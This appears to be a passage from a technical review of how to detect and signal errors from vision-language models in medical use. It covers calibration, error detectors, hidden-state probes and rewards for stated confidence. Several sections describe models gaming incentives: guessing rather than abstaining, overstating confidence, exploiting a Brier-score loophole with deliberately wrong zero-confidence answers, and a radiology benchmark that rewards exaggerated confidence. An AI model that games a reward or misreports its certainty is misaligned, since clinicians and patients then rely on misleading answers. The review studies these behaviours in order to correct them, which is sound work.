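No correction worked consistently across all backbones, imaging types and data sources. Two methods that tie the adapted model's logits to their zero-shot range sometimes had a lower ECE on new data, but their errors were often high on the original data. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to put more distance between the right answer and the rest, had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 combinations on the original data and 4 of 12 on the new data. On tissue slides, it raised the ECE with both backbones tested. It targets underconfidence, which was common on retinal photographs, while the tissue models tended to be overconfident. Medical pretraining usually helped, but MedCLIP was badly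 calibrated on chest X-rays under nearly every method.

Sharifdeen and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, isotonic regression or any model that generates written answers, so their results don't show how well a correction for medical VQA would carry over to a new hospital, but they do make it risky to assume that it would. It is sensible to fit the correction on local cases and refit it whenever the model, the prompt, the scanner or the mix of patients changes. One or two hundred labelled cases may be enough for each fit.

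Checking a strict threshold takes many more labelled cases. Suppose the gate accepts answers with a corrected score of at least 0.98, and 100 labelled cases fall in that range. If the scores are right, about two of those answers should be wrong. But if the true accuracy were only 95%, a sample of 100 would still show two or fewer errors about one time in eight, and the hospital would need to label more cases to tell the difference.

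## Building a separate detector of errors

Platt scaling did not change how the medical models ranked their answers, and a gate with a fixed number of reviewers depends on that ranking. A model computes its probabilities to choose an answer, and its developers did not design them to separate right answers from wrong ones. The second view is that anyone who wants to separate them should build a separate detector, which uses the case and the model's output to estimate whether the output is wrong.

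The best argument for a detector is that the confidence score leaves out useful information. CLIP's score depends only on how similar an image is to each caption on a list. It doesn't reflect how often the model has confused two of those captions before, or how closely the image resembles known examples of the predicted class. A detector can use this information as well as the score, so with enough training data it should rank cases at least as well as the score alone. Byun and colleagues took a small step in this direction with hallucination-aware calibration, which adds one extra signal.

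### One task for every method

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge all such methods on the same task, finding a given classifier's wrong outputs. Separate research fields had tested their methods differently. Work on out-of-distribution detection, for example, tests how well a score picks out images unlike the training data. But a classifier may label an unfamiliar image correctly, and flagging it then wastes a reviewer's time.

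Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among accepted cases over all levels of coverage. A lower value is better. In the thousand-scan example, Model A has an AURC of 0.20 and Model B about 0.075. The weaker model with 500 right answers has the same AUROC as Model B but an AURC of about 0.27. The AURC therefore changes with the classifier's accuracy, which matters because some methods alter the classifier as well as its score. They treat calibration as a separate task from ranking.

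In their own comparison, no method they tested beat the plain softmax score across realistic sources of failure, not even ConfidNet, a network trained specifically to estimate confidence. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker studied medical images in *Failure detection in medical image classification* (2022), since a clinic could refer detected failures to a person. They too found no score that consistently beat softmax, according to Bernhardt's poster on the work. Both studies concern ordinary image classifiers, but they set the standard that a detector for VLMs has to meet.

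### What calibration leaves mixed together

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, try to explain why better calibration does so little for ranking. Let $f(s)$ be the share of right answers among those with score $s$, and let $w(s)$ describe how the scores are distributed. If a gate accepts every answer scoring at least $r$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

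$$\text{Prec}^{+} = \frac{\int_r^1 w(s)f(s)\,ds}{\int_r^1 w(s)\,ds}$$

Under perfect calibration $f(s) = s$, so this share is the average score above the threshold. A group of answers scored 0.6 is calibrated when 40% of them are wrong, so optimizing only for calibration does not reward separating the correct answers in that group from the wrong ones. CLIP's scores are spread widely between 0 and 1, so many groups contain both correct and wrong answers.

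Huang and colleagues replace the straight line $f(s) = s$ with an S-shaped target:

$$\Psi(s) = \frac{\sigma\left(\frac{s-0.5}{\lambda}\right) - \sigma\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}{\sigma\left(\frac{0.5}{\lambda}\right) - \sigma\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how steep the curve is. At $\lambda = 0.1$, answers scored 0.7 should be right 89% of the time and answers scored 0.3 should be right 11%. A very large $\lambda$ brings back the straight line, and a very small one gives a step from 0 to 1. The researchers prove that, for the same distribution of scores, the S-curve gives purer groups on both sides of 0.5 than perfect calibration does.

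They make a stronger claim in their abstract, that standard calibration "inherently impairs" error detection. This is compatible with the earlier proof that a strictly increasing correction doesn't change the ranking, because the theorem holds $w(s)$ fixed, whereas rescaling a real model changes both $w(s)$ and $f(s)$.

Suppose a calibrated model scores 500 scans at 0.7 and 500 at 0.3, so that 350 answers in the first group and 150 in the second are right. Its AUROC is 0.70. A model with the same scores that matched the S-curve would have about 443 right answers in the first group and 57 in the second, for an AUROC of 0.89. But relabelling the original model's scores, from 0.7 to 0.583 and from 0.3 to 0.417, also makes it match the S-curve exactly, and its AUROC is still 0.70.

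The theorem therefore compares two scoring methods with identical score distributions, where one is calibrated and the other follows the S-curve. The two may be models with different accuracy. If every score were 0.7, the calibrated model would be right 70% of the time and the other 89%. The result confirms that calibration doesn't guarantee separation, but it doesn't show that Platt scaling harms the ranking. Methods that retrain the model or correct each image differently can improve or worsen the ranking, so their effect has to be tested. Calibration and separation don't conflict in principle, since a detector that gave every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would achieve both perfectly.

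### Where the gain comes from

The practical method improves the ranking of cases by confidence because it gives each image its own temperature. A small network takes CLIP's logits, the image embedding and the embedding of the predicted caption, and outputs one positive number that multiplies all the logits. CLIP's answer stays the same, but its confidence can rise for one image and fall for another, which can change their order in the ranking.

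Huang and colleagues train the network with a penalty of $\Psi(s)$ for a wrong answer and $1 - \Psi(s)$ for a right one. At their recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05, a wrong answer scored 0.6 has a penalty of 0.88, and a right answer with the same score has a penalty of 0.12. A second term pushes all the probabilities towards the chosen caption when the answer is right and towards an even spread when it is wrong.

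The new network was trained on 16 labelled images per class and tested on six datasets, including textures, flowers and satellite photographs. Averaging the results gives an AUROC of 0.779 for plain CLIP, 0.785 for FeatureClipping, a recent calibration method, and 0.835 for the new network. The gain was largest on EuroSAT satellite images (0.650 to 0.788) and close to zero on bird species (0.807 to 0.812).

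The S-curve probably contributed little to the improvement. Using only the second term of the penalty raised the average AUROC to 0.827, achieving about 85% of the full improvement. That term trains the network on which answers were right and doesn't rely on any theory of reliability curves. The result is therefore good evidence for building detectors but weaker evidence for this particular calibration target.

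### Learning which captions compete

ViLU, the detector that Lafon and colleagues built, predicts failure directly instead of adjusting temperatures. It uses CLIP's embeddings and leaves CLIP unchanged.

1. CLIP picks a caption in its usual way.
2. An attention module compares the image with all the captions, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted caption embeddings. The result summarises which alternatives are plausible for this image.
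3. The detector joins three lists of numbers end to end: the image embedding, the embedding of the predicted caption, and the summary of the alternatives.
4. A small neural network turns the combined list into a failure score between 0 and 1.

During training, the target $y$ is 1 if CLIP was wrong and 0 if it was right. Errors are usually the minority, so the loss multiplies their contribution by

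$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{number right}}{\text{number wrong}}\right)$$

Each error has a weight of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ in a batch where CLIP gets 80% right, and about 3 in a batch where it gets 95% right.

Lafon and colleagues report FPR95, usually defined as the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of right answers. Averaged over 13 image datasets, FPR95 was 70.6% for CLIP's own score and about 30% for ViLU. On ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, the AUROC rose from 0.808 with CLIP's score to 0.895 with ViLU.

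A version of the detector that used only the image, without captions, had an AUROC of 0.787 on ImageNet, below CLIP's own score. Adding the predicted caption raised it to 0.888, and adding the alternatives raised it slightly further. The alternatives helped much more on CC12M, a large set of web images with free-text captions, where the choices change from batch to batch. They raised the AUROC there from 0.889 to 0.952. In one example, CLIP called a container ship an ocean liner, and ViLU caught the error but the image-only detector missed it. The image is clear, but the two names are similar enough to make the choice difficult.

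### Checking the answer against example images

*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustVLM, a method that requires no training. It makes use of two facts: CLIP's image and text embeddings sit in separate regions of the shared space, and two classes can be easier to tell apart by comparing images with images than images with text. In the paper's example, dogs and seaplanes differ by 0.13 in image-to-caption comparisons and by 0.29 in image-to-image comparisons.

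First, the user collects up to 16 labelled images of each class, runs them through a second vision model such as DINOv2, and averages the embeddings into one prototype per class. CLIP then classifies a new image $x$ as class $\hat{y}$ with its usual confidence. Finally, the second model embeds the new image, and the method adds that embedding's similarity to the prototype of the predicted class:

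$$\kappa(x) = \max_y p(y \mid x) + \cos(E_x, P_{\hat{y}})$$

Suppose CLIP labels one head CT "bleeding" with a confidence of 0.88, but the scan's similarity to the bleeding prototype is only 0.35. Another scan has a confidence of 0.72 and a similarity of 0.75. Ranked by confidence alone, the second scan would go to a reviewer first. Adding similarity to confidence gives totals of 1.23 and 1.47, so the first scan goes first instead. Because the total can exceed 1, it isn't a probability, and a hospital that sets its review threshold from costs would have to rescale it.

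On ten specialised image datasets, TrustVLM raised the average AUROC from 0.822 to 0.870 and cut FPR95 from 70% to 54%. It beat CLIP's score with only one example image per class, and the benefit levelled off after about four. Similarity to the prototype detected errors poorly on its own, with an AUROC of 0.772, so it and CLIP's score must detect different errors.

Dong and colleagues also tried using the prototypes to help choose the answer, and the result supports what Jaeger and colleagues wrote about measurement.

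| Use of the prototypes | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 63.6% | 0.822 | 0.189 |
| To check the answer | 63.6% | 0.870 | 0.168 |
| To choose and check the answer | 76.3% | 0.843 | 0.112 |

The last version is a worse detector than the second as measured by AUROC, but the average error rate among accepted cases is a third lower because the model makes fewer errors to begin with. On EuroSAT, accuracy doubled from 42% to 84% while the AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.749. Developers who have labelled images should therefore consider whether to use them to build a detector at all or to make the model more accurate.

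### Probes inside generative models

ViLU and TrustVLM both need a list of candidate classes, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. For generative VLMs, researchers can instead read the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden state $h$ from one layer each time, and record whether the answer was right. A logistic regression then learns to predict correctness:

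$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u^\top h + b))}$$

The fitted weights $u$ and $b$ are the probe. Using it takes one small calculation per answer, whereas measuring agreement between answers requires the model to answer several times. Developers build similar detectors for robots, where the detector has to give a warning before the robot finishes moving.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the probes' AUROC exceeded 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers chose which layer to probe using separate validation data, so this choice did not inflate the result. They also tested the popular shortcut of trusting an answer when the model's attention is concentrated on one part of the image, but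 this concentration had almost no correlation with correctness. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model did better but reached an AUROC of only 0.725.

The AUROC of 0.95 could be off by a few points by chance, because the test set would contain only about 25 of Qwen2-VL's errors. The researchers list 1,000 POPE questions and hold back a fifth of the data for testing, and Qwen2-VL gets 87% of POPE right.

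Probes also do much worse on harder problems. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a test of probes on hidden states taken just before the model answers, using tasks where the model must find the one valid subset of the items in an image. On the largest problems, probes predicted whether an individual item belonged in the subset with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, but their AUROC for predicting whether the whole answer would be right was only 0.52 to 0.61. A model can make a mistake when it combines many facts into an answer, and its hidden state before it starts to write may contain little information about that mistake.

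### Does the detector recognise errors or hard questions?

An error detector can score well by tracking things that merely correlate with errors. VLMs miscount more often in crowded pictures, and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) attributes the high scores of some detectors to this link. Those detectors read the vision encoder's activations and were probably picking up how crowded the scene was. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of a model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness, so a probe can do well by tracking these alone. The probe in that work was also worse at catching failures caused by gaps in the model's ability than at catching near misses, which is bad for safety.

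One way to test whether a detector responds to the answer itself, and not only to the question's difficulty, is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this test to text models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. When the probe compared answers across questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little information about correctness beyond question difficulty. They could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question, so some of the signal concerns the answer itself.

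A detector can be useful without identifying why an answer is doubtful. If crowded images produce more errors, it makes sense to send them to a reviewer, as long as the link between crowding and error holds where the hospital uses the detector. The detector would be of little help to a department that sees mostly crowded images.

### How much survives on new data

The three methods for contrastive models were each tested on a version of this problem. Huang and colleagues trained their network on some classes and tested it on others. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M and applied it to 12 other datasets without further training. Dong and colleagues built prototypes from ImageNet photographs and used them on four ImageNet variants, which include sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes.

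| Detector and measure | Data like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.779 → 0.835 | 0.774 → 0.779 |
| Lafon and colleagues, FPR95 (lower is better) | 70.6% → 29.9% | 70.5% → 68.6% |
| Dong and colleagues, FPR95 (lower is better) | 69.8% → 63.2% | 69.7% → 66.4% |

Each entry gives CLIP's own score first and the detector second. Both trained detectors lose nearly all their advantage. In Lafon and colleagues' results, ViLU does worse than CLIP's score on 4 of the 12 collections, although they write that it consistently outperforms CLIP's score in this test. On car models, its FPR95 was 84%, against 73% for CLIP's score. TrustVLM keeps about half its gain, perhaps because it has no trained parts to overfit, but its test was also easier because the classes stayed the same. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool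 classifiers, its AUROC was slightly below CLIP's.

Huang and colleagues ran a test closer to Dong's, training on ImageNet and testing on two of its variants. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.682 on ImageNet-A and from 0.805 to 0.813 on sketches. None of the four transfer tests used medical images, and a hospital would be unwise to expect more than a small improvement from a detector trained elsewhere.

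### Labels and updates

The detector can be trained on local cases, but this requires examples of the model's failures on them. A model that is right 98% of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and someone has to check all 10,000 to find them. ViLU needed roughly 32,000 labelled images, about 2.5% of ImageNet's training set, to beat CLIP's score.

Smaller detectors need much less labelled data. With 40 labelled images, four for each of EuroSAT's ten classes, Huang and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.732. However, CLIP gets most EuroSAT images wrong, so even 40 images contain many errors to learn from. TrustVLM needs examples of each class but no examples of failure, so it suits an accurate model better. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that clean examples may not be available, and they have not tested TrustVLM on visual question answering.

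Updating the model can also break a probe, because retraining can change what each number in a hidden state means. The damage probably varies with the design. When Mann and colleagues switched off the five units that mattered most to their LLaVA probe, the model's accuracy at identifying objects fell by 8.3 points. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, they could disable about half of one layer with almost no loss. A detector that relies on a handful of units seems the most likely to break after an update. If a vendor serves the model over the internet, the hospital usually can't read hidden states, and it may not know when the model has changed.

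Retraining a detector takes little compute, since Huang and colleagues' network has under 21,000 parameters and trains in less than a minute. The labels on the old test images still apply, so for multiple-choice tasks a hospital can run the new model on those images and find its errors automatically. Free-text reports take longer because an expert has to judge the new wording. TrustVLM's prototypes come from a separate vision model, so they can be reused when the VLM changes, but the hospital would still need to check that the combined score ranks the new model's errors as well as it ranked the old model's.

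## Teaching the model to say when it is unsure

A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its hidden states and may not see token probabilities, but it always receives the answer. Supporters of the third view want the model to state its uncertainty in that answer, either as a confidence level ("pneumothorax, 70% sure") or as an "I don't know" that sends the case to a person. They argue that models seldom do this because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. A model rewarded for accurately expressing uncertainty should learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and any user could then read the warning without a second model or labelled cases.

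### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple version of the incentive argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should answer however small $p$ is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

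"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. Of two equally capable models, the one that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore the one that abstains, and a developer who picks versions by benchmark score will choose the model that guesses. Most of these benchmarks use only text, but the argument applies to any type of input.

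Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence target $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. A target of 0.75 makes a wrong answer cost 3 points, and a target of 0.9 makes it cost 9. This is Chow's rule turned into an exam. At a target of 0.9, an error leaves the model 10 points worse off than a right answer and an abstention leaves it 1 point worse off, as if an error cost ten reviews. Because the question itself contains the target, one model could serve both a photo app that wants a best guess and a clinic that wants no answer below 90%.

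The argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but it is harder to establish how much real overconfidence comes from grading. The paper's best evidence is a pair of OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The argument also depends on the model having a usable estimate of $p$. No reward can teach a model to report that a scan is too dark to read if its internal state is the same for dark scans and clear ones.

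### What models state when asked

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of stated confidence in VLMs, gives a rough baseline. The researchers asked models to reason step by step, answer, and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions covered university-level problems with images, instructional videos, facts about pictures, and mathematics with diagrams. The researchers sorted the models into three groups: those tuned mainly to follow instructions, those that reason at length in text, and those that keep using the image as they reason. The table shows six models on two of the tests, MMMU-Pro (university subjects) and MathVision (mathematics).

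| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasons with images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Reasons with images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Reasons in text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | Follows instructions | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Follows instructions | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
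| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Follows instructions | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

Most of the models were badly overconfident. OpenAI's o3 was the exception, and accuracy alone can't explain why. On MMMU-Pro it was only about 3 points more accurate than o1, but its calibration error was a fifth as large.

Xuan and colleagues think the explanation is reasoning that keeps returning to the image. They find some support for this in IsoBench, a set of problems that exist both as pictures and as text, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. Most models overstated their confidence more when they had to read the same facts from an image. ECE rose from 0.109 with text to 0.265 with pictures for o1, from 0.131 to 0.216 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.200 to 0.431 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But o3 was better calibrated with pictures, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.081 for text.

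This is suggestive, but only two of the models reason with images. Both are closed models from OpenAI, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why these two did better. OpenAI may have trained them differently in some way it hasn't published. Most of the advantage also comes from o3. On MathVista, another mathematics test, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.388, hardly better than the small Qwen model's 0.418. The comparison relies on ECE, which doesn't show whether o3's less confident answers were the wrong ones. All these models are now more than a year old.

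Changing the prompt improves calibration a little. Xuan and colleagues had a model describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then answer the question and rate its confidence again. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on IsoBench's images, this lowered the ECE from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. That error is still far too large for the confidence ratings to serve as a gate. Byun and colleagues had similarly modest results from rewording their prompts.

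### Better information inside the model

A model's stated confidence could be inaccurate because the model has no internal signal of its own reliability, or because it has one but doesn't express it correctly. The second problem is much easier to fix with training. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tried to distinguish the two by comparing stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens.

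The study tested two open models with about 2 billion parameters each on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate a phone camera, such as blur, glare and poor light, at three levels of severity, which made 19 conditions per model including the clean photographs. SmolVLM almost never gave a confidence number, whatever the prompt. Qwen2-VL-2B gave nearly the same number every time, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition.

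| Condition (Qwen2-VL-2B) | Approximate errors per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Moderate glare | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

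The clean result means very little because it depends on where a single error falls in the ranking. Most of the other conditions have the same weakness. But in the middle rows, which had 7 to 13 errors each, token probability beat stated confidence by a wide margin every time. SmolVLM's token probabilities also ranked its answers better than chance, though less reliably, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.96.

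In the severe low-light condition (last row), Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 from the clean level and its average token probability by 0.06. The reported accuracies imply about 143 errors across all 19 conditions. More than half were in severe low light, where neither score was much use for detecting them. Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the image is passed to the model.

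The near-constant 0.9 may come partly from the wording of the prompt, as Ferdous accepts. The template that worked for Qwen2-VL contained an example answer with a confidence of 85, which the model may have been imitating. Even so, the middle rows support the third view, because they suggest that a model can hold useful information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. For the dark photographs, however, the token probabilities contained little such information for training to bring out.

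Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Instinct vs. Reflection* that larger models, both open and closed, also often show a gap between token and stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. They treat disagreement as a warning sign and fit a logistic regression, much like Platt scaling, to both scores and their level of agreement. The method needs labelled cases and access to token probabilities, so the hospital that sees only text can't use it and needs the developer to improve the stated confidence itself.

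### Rewarding the true probability

A developer can penalise the model by the Brier score of its stated confidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.21 if the model states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.5 and 0.30 if it states 1.

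Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome is essential, because penalizing the plain distance would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. The expected loss would then be $p(1-c) + (1-p)c$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct and $c$ is the stated confidence. For the same answer, with $p = 0.7$, the expected loss would be 0.42 if the model honestly reported 0.7 and 0.30 if it claimed certainty.

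The Brier penalty has a loophole of its own, however. A model can avoid all loss by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues (2025) for text models, closes the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $y - (c-y)^2$, and its expected value simplifies to

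$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model still does best by stating $c = p$, which gives it an average score of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, while an answer that is 70% likely to be right and stated with 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average.

In training, the model answers the same question several times and a program computes the reward for each attempt. The training algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Training does not use $p$ directly, only whether each attempt was right. But over many similar questions, stating a confidence of 0.9 lowers the average reward if such answers are right only 60% of the time. The mathematics guarantees calibrated confidence only for a model that has fully maximised this reward, and only on cases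 like those in training.

Developers can use other proper scoring rules in the same way. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, which trains models with a logarithmic rule that penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. One version of ConRad gives a single confidence for the whole report. Another gives one for each sentence, so that a radiologist can go straight to the doubtful claims, although findings missing from the draft get no score. The paper reports substantially better calibration and, in a clinical evaluation, report-level scores that agreed well with clinicians' judgment.

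### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A VLM can get an answer wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) argues that a single confidence score mixes these two sources of error, and that fluent reasoning can hide a poor reading of the image. Its method trains the model to produce two scores, one for its reading of the image and one for its reasoning.

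1. The model describes the image and states a visual confidence $v$.
2. It reasons from the description to an answer and states a reasoning confidence $r$.
3. A formula, the harmonic mean, combines them into one confidence, $\Phi = 2vr/(v+r)$.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. With $v = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, it gives 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.60. The harmonic mean isn't derived from probability theory. If the answer needed both steps to succeed and the two were independent, the probability of success would be the product, 0.27. But the Brier penalty applies to the combined score $\Phi$, so training can adjust $v$ and $r$ to make $\Phi$ match how often the answers are correct.

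Training the visual confidence is harder, because nobody has labelled which descriptions are correct. Xiao and colleagues replace the missing labels with a proxy. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities for the description change, using the KL divergence $D$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A small change suggests that the model was hardly using the image. They also measure the average entropy $H$ of the description's tokens, which is high when the model wavers between words. The visual certainty is

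$$S = \log D - \log H$$

(leaving out two small constants that prevent division problems). They rescale $S$ within each training batch to between 0 and 1 and penalise the squared difference between this value and $v$. The method also adjusts the penalties on individual words by up to 10%, so that the least certain words of the description count more in a failed attempt.

This target is only a proxy for correctness. A model can depend heavily on the image and generate its words with little uncertainty, yet still misread the image. The rescaling also gives an average description a target of 0.5 regardless of how many images the model reads correctly, so $v$ is a relative score, not the probability that the model read the image correctly. To check the proxy, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 generated descriptions. The proxy separated those judged correct from those judged incorrect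 with an AUROC of 0.746, which is useful but far from ground truth, and the judge, itself a VLM, could also be wrong.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on thirteen benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, logic and science. Their results for Qwen3-VL-4B show what each part contributes.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
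| Brier reward, one confidence (RLCR) | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Brier reward, two confidences | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| With the visual certainty target | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| With adjusted word penalties (full method) | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Splitting the confidence score in two helped only when the visual half had its own target. Almost four fifths of the fall in ECE came from the plain Brier reward with a single score, and part of that must be due to the rise in accuracy, since a model that reports 90% confidence is less overconfident if it gets more answers right. The rise in AUROC from near chance to 0.763 is stronger evidence for the third view, because Platt scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B ended up at almost the same level, with an AUROC of 0.764 and an ECE of 0.071.

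The trained model's confidence also dropped sharply when the image was missing. Xiao and colleagues deleted the pictures from DynaMath, a set of illustrated mathematics problems, and kept the questions. The original model's average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698, RLCR's from 0.937 to 0.532, and the full method's from 0.834 to 0.218. A missing picture is about the easiest visual failure to recognise, but the original model's confidence still averaged about 70%.

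None of the thirteen benchmarks specifically tests medicine or driving, and the 4B model's calibration was much worse on less familiar material. Its ECE was 0.026 on ViRL-39K, the collection that supplied the training questions, but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, which covers many university subjects. The best competing method had nearly the same ECE on MMMU-Pro, 0.340. A hospital would therefore probably need a version trained on medical cases. If it rents a closed model, only the vendor can do that training, so patients' protection depends on whether the vendor chooses to reward the model for expressing doubt.

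### A radiology exam with an "I don't know" option

Vendors respond to benchmarks, as the incentive argument assumes, and radiology now has one that gives credit for restraint. The first version measured accuracy on 50 difficult cases (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model of the time, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later the same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, tested Google's new model, which scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

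*AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, from The Decoder, reports results for 16 models on the 200 cases in RadLE 2.0. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0. The panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758.

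Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on handover, an index that combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles, and how well it passes on the doubtful ones. A hospital that chose the most accurate model would therefore not get the one that was best at deferring.

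The lowest-ranked models behaved much as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the laboratory, several models would have scored much better by answering less often. Developers appear able to change this behavior. The Decoder reports that Meta cut its model's hallucination rate nearly in half by having it decline more often, while xAI's Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinates more. Declining more often would reduce errors even if a model chose the cases at random, so the lead on handover is better evidence that Meta's model declines the right cases.

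The scoring rule has a flaw, though, if gains and losses match at every level of confidence. Let an answer put $s$ points at stake, won if it is right and lost if it is wrong. Its expected score is

$$ps - (1-p)s = s(2p-1)$$

Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above 0.5. By Chow's rule, that threshold is right only if an error is as bad as two reviews, which seems far too lenient for a missed cancer. Once $p$ is above 0.5, a larger stake also always raises the expected score. Suppose confidence levels 1 to 4 stake 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points, which the model gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. A model that is 60% sure on each of 100 cases expects 50 points if it honestly chooses level 1, but 200 if it claims level 4 throughout.

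So the rule penalizes models that are usually wrong, but it rewards moderately accurate ones for overstating their confidence. A model optimized only for the score would use only the top confidence level and "I don't know". This distorts the ranking only if a model or its developer optimizes for the rule, which becomes more likely as a benchmark gains influence. Making losses grow faster than gains as confidence rises would fix this. For example, if medium confidence won or lost 6 points and high confidence won 7 or lost 15, high confidence would have a better expected score than medium only when the model was more than 90% certain.

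At top confidence, a correct answer gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Someone who answered all 200 cases at that level would need to get about 75% right to match the radiologists' score of 988.7, and about 69% right to match the best model. The gap is real but narrower than it looks from the raw totals. The laboratory plans to add new models as they appear and to publish a full paper.

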